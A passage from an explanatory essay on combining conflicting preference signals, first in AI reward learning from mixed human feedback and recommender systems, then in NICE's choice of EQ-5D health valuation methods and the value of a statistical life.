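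P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C

Here r(c) is the reward, or value to her, of the behaviour that option c represents, and β measures how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she picks at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the logit response model. The kinds of feedback differ mainly in the set of options she chooses from.

| Feedback to a robot | Options the person chose from |
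|---|---|
| Comparison | The two courses of action she was shown |
| Demonstration | Every course of action she could have taken |
| Correction | Every change she could have made to the robot's movement |
| Switching it off | Switching it off or letting it carry on |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given |

The options a person could have chosen affect what their feedback means. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

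The operator can treat an evening's viewing as a demonstration and a survey answer as a comparison. Suppose it thinks the woman is equally likely to want long or short evenings, and assigns these values.

| Evening | Value if she wants long evenings | Value if she wants short evenings |
|---|---|---|
| No videos | 0 | 1 |
| One hour | 1 | 2 |
| Two hours | 2 | 0 |

She watches for two hours. With β = 1, the probability of this is 0.665 if she wants long evenings and 0.090 if she wants short ones. The survey then asks her to choose between one hour and two hours, and she picks one hour. The probability of that answer is 0.269 if she wants long evenings and 0.881 if she wants short ones. Multiplying gives 0.665 × 0.269 = 0.179 for long evenings and 0.090 × 0.881 = 0.079 for short ones, so the probability that she wants long evenings is 0.179/(0.179 + 0.079), or about 69%.

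If the operator thinks her viewing is less reliable than her answers and halves β for the viewing alone, the result falls to about 45%, and the operator would now conclude from the same evidence that she probably wants short evenings. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating how rational people are can badly damage what a system learns from them. It recommends estimating β from real data for each type of feedback, which helped even when people had systematic biases. A system can also use β to decide whom to ask, because random errors carry information about how close two options are in value. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system that knows how error-prone each of its teachers is often learns more from the less rational ones.

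Multiplying probabilities also assumes that each piece of feedback is independent once we know what she wants. Ten evenings of two hours each would raise the odds of "long" to about 485 million to one, and no plausible number of survey answers could overturn that. But if autoplay kept her watching on all ten evenings, they in effect repeat the same mistake and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

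### What mixed feedback adds

Different kinds of feedback can each supply information that the others lack. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons later refined what it had learned. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that enough comparisons leave less ambiguity about rewards than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, including ones with different starting points. However, Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment. The operator may therefore learn more by observing the woman in a new situation than by adding another survey.

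How the methods are combined also matters. Earlier work, including by Metz and colleagues, trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and then combined the models. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, with a separate response model for each. On its scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the performance of an agent trained on the true rewards. On a simulated spacecraft landing, averaging separate reward models scored 60 and the joint method scored 94. On a grid with a cliff, the scores were 55 and 100. Separately trained models have different scales, so one can dominate the average by accident.

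Using more kinds of feedback did not always help. Demonstrations alone scored 116 on the spacecraft landing, better than all four kinds together. When the researchers held the total amount of feedback fixed on the grid tasks, a single informative kind often beat a mixture.

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when one response model is wrong, for example when it underestimates how noisy people's comparisons are. The table shows how much of its normal performance each method kept on two grid tasks.

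| Wrongly modelled feedback | That kind alone | All four kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 25–79% | 90% |
| Ratings | 51–72% | 100% |
| Stops | 22–35% | 90–100% |
| Demonstrations | 10–19% | 38–50% |

The mixture made up for mistaken assumptions about comparisons, ratings and stops, but not about demonstrations. One reason may be that the method treats every step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so a mistaken assumption about those choices counts many times. This is worrying for the video app, because the woman's viewing is a kind of demonstration and is also where temptation and autoplay would do the most damage. The feedback was simulated, and real people's errors may be harder to make up for.

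### Keeping several possibilities open

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) deals with sources that conflict. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words may assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices may assign a high probability to her preferring cake. At least one of them has a wrong response model. If we multiply their probabilities, every possible reward function has a very low probability under one system or the other, and the function with the highest product may be nonsense.

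Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose keeping a spread of reward functions instead. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates behaviour that follows each of the two original functions, mixes the two behaviours in random proportions and, for each mixture, finds a reward function that would produce it. They prove that, whatever Alice wants, acting on any function in this spread is at least as good for her on average as acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee gives little protection if both originals are badly wrong, and it may not hold in a new environment with new options.

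One test of MIRD used a simulated kitchen, where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. The agent avoids actions that would make it much harder to satisfy any of the reward functions it considers possible. When one source valued only cake and the other only toast, the best plan was to make dough and then wait for more information. An agent that added the two reward functions always made toast, because the toast reward was larger. MIRD was among the methods that favored the larger reward least often, though it sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

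One of the alternatives treated the two sources as readings of the same value with a fixed amount of error, as the precision-weighted mean does. In a test where both sources gave cake a positive value (1 and 0.1), it estimated the value at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That implies a chance of about 22% that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent refused to bake one. The fixed error made the agent too unsure when its sources agreed, just as it made the operator too sure when 10 and 4 conflicted.

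In another test, the first source gave cake a value of 3, the second gave toast a value of 3, and both gave pasta a value of 1. MIRD made dough, which used up flour that could have become pasta. This is sensible if one of the sources is right overall. But the first source could be wrong about cake and the second wrong about toast, in which case Alice would like pasta best. A variant of MIRD that allows for this kept the flour. The variant guards against more mistakes, but its agent gets less done while it waits.

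### Calibrating behaviour with a trusted signal

Sometimes one signal is much more trustworthy than the others but too rare to use alone. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) used such a signal to work out how much weight Twitter should give to common behaviours like clicks and replies. The signal was a user pressing "See less often" on a tweet Twitter had sent them as a notification. The researchers assumed that nobody presses this on a tweet they value, and called the signal the anchor.

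To see how an anchor works in a simplified case, suppose users press "See less often" on 1% of the tweets they don't value and on none of those they do. If they press it on 0.3% of the tweets they click, then they don't value about 30% of those tweets, so there is about a 70% chance that they value a tweet they click. The same calculation works for replies or any other behaviour.

It goes wrong, though, if people are more likely to press the button after clicking, as they were on Twitter, probably because they wanted to look at a tweet before judging it. A model that ignored this estimated a 32% chance that a user valued a tweet they had clicked, below the 50% it started from before using any data on behaviour. After the researchers allowed for it, the model's estimates were 65% for a click, 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for a reply.

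These figures look reasonable, but the researchers did not test whether users were happier with tweets chosen this way. The 93% for replies is also hard to reconcile with Epstein and colleagues' finding that replies on X were almost unrelated to users' stated values. The two studies measured different things, but the anchor may also explain part of the discrepancy. Someone who enjoys an angry argument will reply and has no reason to press "See less often", so the model counts the tweet as valued.

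Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of anchor helps determine what "value" means. They decided against using likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. A company that chose a different anchor, such as a survey answer given the next morning, could get different weights from the same clicks. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report on recommendation algorithms, recommends designing for long-term value to users, but a platform that does this still has to decide which signal of long-term value to trust.

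### Four rules for acting on a conflict

Suppose the operator has combined the methods as far as it can, but the woman's viewing and survey answers still support different settings. The table shows how five options score under each method.

| Option | Viewing | Survey | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Play more videos automatically | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
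| Stop after an hour | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Suggest stopping after an hour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Replace dull videos with better ones | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

If the operator picks the option with the highest average score, it will play more videos automatically. Averaging uses all the scores, but here it selects an option that is worthless according to the survey. The result also depends on the units, since doubling every survey score would give stopping after an hour the highest average.

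If the operator acts only where the methods agree, it will replace the dull videos, because that is the only change both methods rate above doing nothing. Like Bernheim and Rangel's test, this rule lets either method block a ranking. It is unlikely to do harm unless both methods are wrong, but here it gains only one point on each scale. The rule also favours whatever setting is in place. If the app already stopped after an hour, no other option would be rated higher by both methods.

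If the operator maximises the worst-case score, it will suggest stopping after an hour, which scores at least 4 by either method. But this rule gives a method that is almost certainly wrong as much weight as a reliable one. It also requires both scales to have the same zero, because adding 5 to every survey score would change the choice to replacing dull videos.

The last rule is to ask the woman when the methods disagree. Suppose each method is equally likely to be right. If she can always say which one is, asking leads to an option worth either 10 or 9, an average of 9.5, compared with 5 for the option with the highest average. Asking still does better if she picks the right method more than about 53% of the time. This comparison ignores the burden of interrupting her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how they like their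 walls painted before it would bake a cake. The operator should therefore save its questions for decisions that matter or are hard to reverse.

The question should also be one that people with different preferences would answer differently. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of quarantining a traveller. Deciding whether to quarantine a traveller with symptoms and no test result reveals something about how a person weighs public health against freedom. The same decision about a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test reveals nothing about this, because nobody would quarantine them. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people may find it hard to judge options in the abstract, which is another reason to let the woman try each setting first.

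### Why the weights are a choice between methods

An operator that can't ask may settle on a mixture, such as 60% survey and 40% viewing. The weights may decide the result, even though a mixture can look neutral. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, which the assistant interprets as an hour being nine times as bad as a dollar. Her past bookings suggest the reverse, that a dollar is nine times as bad as an hour. The table shows which of four flights, with toy prices, a weighted average of the two valuations would select.

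| Weight on what Alice said | Flight selected |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | $1, 9 hours |
| 12.5% to 59% | $2, 5 hours |
| 59% to 81% | $6, 2 hours |
| Above 81% | $9, 1 hour |

Every flight is the best choice under some weighting, so setting the weights effectively decides which flight is booked. Equal weights favor the five-hour flight, but using them assumes that Alice's words and her bookings are equally good evidence. As with credences in moral theories, the weights matter too much here to be set arbitrarily, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the assistant check with Alice before booking.

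Baur and colleagues' method needs a response model and a noise level for each kind of feedback. These act as weights, although Baur and colleagues say the method removes the need to decide how much each kind should count. In the example with long and short evenings, halving β for the woman's viewing reversed the conclusion. The operator could estimate β from data, but it would need to know what she wanted on at least some evenings to find out how often her viewing goes against what she wants. It would have to learn that from another method and trust the answer.

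## How public bodies have chosen: health and risk of death

A health service usually has to apply one set of values to everybody, whereas the operator of a video app can let each user change her own settings. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses which treatments the National Health Service should fund. To compare a migraine drug with a cancer drug, it needs to know how bad people think it is to live with migraine, and the answer depends on how researchers ask.

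NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are the length of life multiplied by the value of a person's health. Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. Ten years in a health state valued at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. A negative value means people consider the state worse than being dead.

Patients describe their health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three levels for each, which gives 243 possible health states, and the newer version offers five, which gives 3,125. Researchers ask members of the public, rather than the patients, to value some of these states by imagining living in them, then use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of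 life*, explain that this reflects a belief that the views of taxpayers and potential patients should count, not only those of current patients. This normative assumption comes before any choice of method.

### One state of health, three values

Suppose an interviewer asks a man to imagine living for ten years with moderate pain and some trouble walking, and then dying.

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between ten years in the health state being valued and a treatment that either gives them ten years of full health or kills them at once. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 85%, the state has a value of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

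In a time trade-off, a respondent chooses between ten years in a given health state and a shorter life in full health. If the respondent finds seven years in full health equally good, the state's value is 7/10 = 0.70.

On a rating scale from 0 (the worst health he can imagine) to 100 (the best), he puts the state at 60 and being dead at 10. Because death has a value of 0 in QALYs, the researcher converts his rating of 60 to (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.56.

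The table shows what each answer would imply for a treatment that costs £60,000 and restores full health for the ten years.

| Method | Value of the state | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.85 | 1.5 | £40,000 |
| Time trade-off | 0.70 | 3.0 | £20,000 |
| Rating scale | 0.56 | 4.4 | £13,500 |

If the health service would pay up to £30,000 per QALY, it would reject the treatment based on the man's first answer and fund it based on either of the others.

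In a discrete choice experiment, the fourth common method, people see two health states and say which is better. Researchers infer how much each health problem matters from many such choices, much as developers fit a reward model to comparisons. If the questions mention neither death nor length of life, the results show only how states compare with one another, and researchers need another method to place them on the scale from dead to full health.

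### Why the methods differ

A standard gamble measures a person's attitude to risk as well as to pain. Someone who dreads even a small chance of immediate death will accept the gamble only at very good odds, so the health state will get a high value even if they strongly dislike it.

A time trade-off involves no risk, but his answer depends on how he feels about the future. The years he gives up come at the end of his life, so he will give them up more easily if distant years matter less to him. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, seven healthy years are worth about 75% as much as ten, so his answer would imply a value of 0.75 instead of 0.70. A strong reluctance to lose any years would distort his answer in the other direction. Brouwer points out in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, a report that NICE commissioned, that the usual calculation corrects for neither effect.

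A person rating a health state can give it a low mark without risking or giving up anything. Åström, Thet Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, reviewed 308 articles and found that this was the most common criticism of rating scales. The ends of the scale also varied. In 38% of the articles they were the worst and best imaginable health, and in 16% they were death and perfect health, so a mark of 60 did not always mean the same thing. But ratings are quick and cheap to collect, and some researchers have used them with children as young as five.

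Many health economists prefer methods that make people choose, but they still have to decide which choice to offer. A patient's fear of risk is relevant when he is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, but much less relevant to the value of a safe pill for arthritis.

### The values NICE rejected

For decades, NICE relied on values from time trade-off interviews with the British public in the early 1990s. Those values put more than a third of the 243 states below zero, a far larger share than in other countries. They also included a deduction of 0.269 for any state with an extreme problem, on top of the deductions for individual problems. Critics thought this way of modelling the answers had stretched the scale.

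Devlin and colleagues set out to replace these values with new ones for the five-level questionnaire. In 2012 and 2013, interviewers visited 996 people across England, who each completed ten time trade-offs and seven choices between pairs of states. When someone considered a state worse than death, the interviewer added ten years of full health before the ten years in that state, so that the person had more time to give up. If the person was indifferent between these 20 years and five years of full health, the state's value was (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. The lowest possible value was −1.

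When the two methods were analysed separately, pain mattered most in both, followed by anxiety or depression and then mobility. Devlin and colleagues combined them in one statistical model because they considered them complementary: the trade-offs linked the values to death and full health, and the choices added information about how states compare. Only 5.1% of states came out worse than death, and the worst state had a value of −0.285, compared with −0.594 in the older values. Treatments for very poor health would therefore have produced smaller gains under the new values than under the older ones.

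The trade-off answers had serious problems. Almost 40% of them were exactly 1, 0.5 or 0, which suggests that many people settled for a convenient number. The share of states that people valued below zero also varied with the interviewer. EuroQol, the foundation that runs the EQ-5D, later introduced stricter rules for interviews, and said that under those rules the team would have kept only 138 of 998 interviews. It said that interviewers had often departed from the script, and that its new checks would have caught this early. The other 860 people did not necessarily give false answers.

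Combining the methods could not fully correct these answers. Brouwer found that a simple model of the trade-offs alone gave values ranging almost from 0 to 1, with hardly any states worse than death. The choice experiment could not show how far below zero the scale should go, because its questions never mentioned death. The researchers therefore had to set the length of the scale from the trade-off data, which they had reason to doubt.

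An independent team also criticised the modelling. For example, the model treated answers of exactly 1 as if the underlying figure could be higher, although nothing is better than full health. The researchers did this because nobody could give an answer above 1, so errors could only lower the average for mild states. The final model had also failed to converge, meaning the computer had not settled on a stable solution. The researchers replied that other models gave similar results. They had wanted to publish some of these alternatives, which would have made the values easier to check but harder to use. Their steering group, which included officials from NICE and the Department of Health, told them to publish a single model to prevent "gaming by potential users".

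Brouwer recommended a new study, mainly because better data would give people more confidence in the result. He did not conclude that the existing values were wrong. They looked much like those of other countries, and nobody has a true set of values to compare them with. He likened using two methods to owning two watches that show different times, since their average need not be nearer the truth than either watch.

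NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* weighed the cost and delay of a new study against the risk of misallocating public money with values that did not represent the public. After hearing from four experts in 2019, NICE decided against the English values. Its *Position statement* told companies to keep collecting data with the five-level questionnaire but to convert the answers to the three-level values.

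### The 2026 values

The steering group for the new study decided to use time trade-off alone because of criticisms of the choice experiment and the combined model, according to *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023). The decision was therefore based more on the problems in England than on proof that time trade-off is the better measure. The Netherlands had also collected both trade-off and choice data and based its values on the trade-off data alone.

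The researchers wrote down their quality rules in advance. They flagged an interview if any of the following happened:

- the interviewer did not explain how to value states worse than death
- the first practice question took less than three minutes
- the ten trade-offs together took less than five minutes
- the participant valued the worst state at least 0.5 above the state he valued lowest

If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the researchers retrained the interviewer and dropped their data. Participants also saw the ranking that their answers implied and could mark any states they would reconsider. The researchers excluded the answers for those states, but participants could not replace them.

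*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 people in 2023, 92% of them by video. It reports that usual activities and anxiety or depression had more influence on the new values than on those from the 1990s.

| | 1990s values | English values | 2026 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Time trade-off | Time trade-off and choice experiment | Time trade-off |
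| Levels in the questionnaire | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
| NICE's decision | In use until 2026 | Rejected | Adopted |

In April 2026, NICE consulted on adopting the new values. Its *Case for adopting the new UK EQ-5D-5L value set* argued that the old values were out of date because the population, medicine and public awareness of health had all changed since the early 1990s. It also cited the quality of the new study. A separate team had reviewed the study's plan, checked the data at set points and tested whether the modelling was error-free and reproducible. Patients and members of the public had helped shape the study, and a journal had published it after peer review.

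These are good reasons to trust the process, but they do not directly support NICE's conclusion that the new values more accurately reflect what the public wants. Although careful interviews reduce careless answers, discounting and reluctance to give up years of life still affect the results of even a well-run time trade-off.

NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In its consultation, NICE planned to apply the values to new evaluations and not to reopen old decisions just to use them.

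### Which treatments gain and lose

The worst states in the old and new sets have almost the same value, but most states between the worst and full health have higher values in the new set. The average value across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) found that values rose most for people in poor health, which narrows the gap in value between poor and good health.

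Suppose the value assigned to poor health rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the value assigned to fairly good health rises from 0.70 to 0.78. A cancer drug and a migraine drug each cost £30,000. The cancer drug gives a patient two more years in fairly good health, and the migraine drug moves a patient from poor to fairly good health for ten years.

| | QALYs, old values | Cost per QALY | QALYs, new values | Cost per QALY |
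|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 | £21,400 | 2 × 0.78 = 1.56 | £19,200 |
| Migraine drug | 10 × 0.20 = 2.00 | £15,000 | 10 × 0.13 = 1.30 | £23,100 |

The migraine drug was better value for money under the old values, but the cancer drug is under the new ones.

Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 real decisions to estimate the effect. They did not have the patients' own answers, so they converted the average values in each case using a survey in which 50,000 people completed both versions of the questionnaire. NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* gives the median changes.

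| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The direction of the change was consistent across all 17 cancer decisions and across all 11 decisions in the last group, which included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis and sleep apnoea. Results were mixed in the middle group, where seven of the 11 treatments became better value. The size of the changes is less certain. NICE warned that 11 decisions could not represent every treatment that improves quality of life, and that most of them involved very small gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change. After looking at confidential prices, it did not expect patients to lose much access to these treatments.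 Lamb reports, however, that the industry's own review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose some medicines or face restrictions on them, though drug companies have an interest in a more generous policy.

Biz and colleagues found that the two sets also rank some health states in opposite orders, so a change in a patient's health could count as an improvement under one set and a deterioration under the other. They attribute this to differences in the participants, the interviews and the modelling. Some of the apparent change in public opinion since the 1990s may therefore be due to changes in method.

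### Questions about oneself and questions about society

In a time trade-off, people imagine their own life and decide what they would give up for better health. NICE uses their answers to decide how to divide a budget between strangers. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that these are different questions and can have different answers. (OHE is the Office of Health Economics, where several of the researchers behind the rejected English values worked.)

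When researchers ask what the health service should do for people near the end of life, many respondents say it should put better quality of life ahead of longer life. The new values instead favour treatments that extend life. The two results can be consistent. A woman might refuse to give up a year of her own life to avoid moderate pain, and still think the health service should relieve many people's pain before it extends a few dying patients' lives by a month. This resembles the difference between what people want as consumers and as citizens.

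NICE deals with part of the problem in a separate step. It multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients with the condition stand to lose enough healthy life, and it justified this rule by citing what the public thinks is fair. Separating the steps is sensible because it lets analysts see how much of a decision comes from how people value their own health and how much from a judgement about fairness. But OHE argues that the current weights do not match public opinion well. NICE also set the weights when it used the old health values, so changing those values can upset the balance the weights were meant to achieve.

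### The value of a statistical life

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, for example by adding a crash barrier to a road. They usually do not know whose life the barrier will save, so they ask how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. The value of a statistical life is that amount divided by the reduction in risk.

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay £200 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This does not mean that any of them would accept £2 million in exchange for certain death.

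Economists can infer the same figure from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays £500 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death, the workers' choices imply a value of £500 × 5,000 = £2.5 million.

Wage studies have the advantage that workers really receive the money and run the risk. But workers may not know how dangerous a job is, and dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting too, which could account for some of the extra pay. The people who mind danger least are the most likely to take such jobs. Wage studies also cover people of working age, whereas a policy on air pollution may mainly protect older people who are already ill.

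A survey can ask the people a policy would protect how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, but the payment is hypothetical and the probabilities are tiny. If respondents offer £200 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and also £200 to remove a risk twice as large, the first answer implies a value of £2 million per death prevented and the second implies £1 million. Answers to the survey about migrating birds were similarly insensitive to quantity.

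Selective publication can inflate both kinds of estimate. Suppose the true value is £2 million and three equally noisy studies find −£1 million, £2 million and £5 million. The negative figure would mean that people want to be paid for more safety, which looks like a mistake, so the researchers may not publish it. If they don't, the average of the published estimates is £3.5 million.

Analysts can look for selective publication by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, both should give similar results on average. If studies with a standard error of £2 million average £4 million, and those with a standard error of £1 million average £3 million, extending the line to a standard error of zero gives a corrected value of £2 million. The correction is uncertain, because small studies may differ from large ones for good reasons, such as covering a more dangerous industry.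 An analyst should still correct the wage studies and the surveys separately before comparing them, since a gap between the published averages may come from what researchers chose to publish rather than from the methods.

### An order of preference for methods

The British Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to appraising policies, deals with conflicts between methods partly by having analysts start with market prices. Where no suitable price exists, they can use revealed preference, stated preference or measures of well-being.

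The economic case for this order is that a market price comes from many people spending their own money. Revealed preference methods also rely on real decisions, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses on quiet and noisy streets. Stated preference methods do not, but they can cover things that have no observable effect on any market.

Well-being methods infer what something is worth by comparing its effect on people's satisfaction with life to the effect of extra income, without asking people to value it. If a quieter street raises residents' satisfaction by 0.1 points and an extra £1,000 of annual income raises it by 0.05, the quieter street is worth £2,000 a year. If the extra income raises satisfaction by only 0.02, the quieter street is worth £5,000 a year. Because the effect of income is hard to estimate, the valuations can be very unreliable even when the effect of the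 quieter street is well established.

Ranking methods in this way makes it harder for a department to pick whichever one supports its project, but the ranking is a poor guide when the higher-ranked method measures the wrong thing. House prices show what buyers will pay for quiet, but if most buyers do not know that night-time noise can damage their health, a survey that first explains the danger may measure informed preferences better. Health is an even clearer exception, because patients in a public health service do not buy their treatment at a market price. NICE therefore has little behaviour to go on and has to rely on what people say.

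### What decided the matter

Reliability was the most visible factor in NICE's decisions. NICE rejected the English values because it doubted the data and the modelling, and it accepted the 2026 values after a study designed to meet those objections. But reliability cannot explain why NICE used time trade-off in the first place, since a rating scale may give very consistent results. Even well-run interviews cannot show whether a person's attitude to risk or to time should affect the value of their health.

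Economists want people to give something up when they state a preference. Both the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life, and the standard gamble, in which they risk death, meet that requirement, so the choice between them depended more on precedent than on theory. The 1990s values came from time trade-offs, and researchers in more than 30 countries have since used the method with the newer questionnaire. Brouwer also gives the practical reason that a time trade-off places each state directly on the scale that QALYs require. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a method, but they would have favoured the standard gamble if researchers had adopted it first.

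NICE also favoured the old values because they were already in use. It still had to decide which drugs to fund, so its caution about interviews from 2012 and 2013 meant relying until 2026 on interviews from the early 1990s. NICE held the English values to a demanding standard but kept using the old ones despite their well-known faults. It would have been fairer to ask which set was less likely to mislead. Cost gave NICE a reason to avoid the delay, but it still waited for a better study.

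Before the consultation, NICE said that its assessment of the effects on treatments would be "an educational exercise" and would not influence whether it adopted the values. This was a sound rule, because the fact that a psoriasis drug now looks more expensive is not evidence about how people value their health. If NICE thinks such drugs deserve more support, it can pay more for them openly or change its weights for severity. However, the rule was not tested severely, because NICE expected little harm to patients once companies adjusted their prices.
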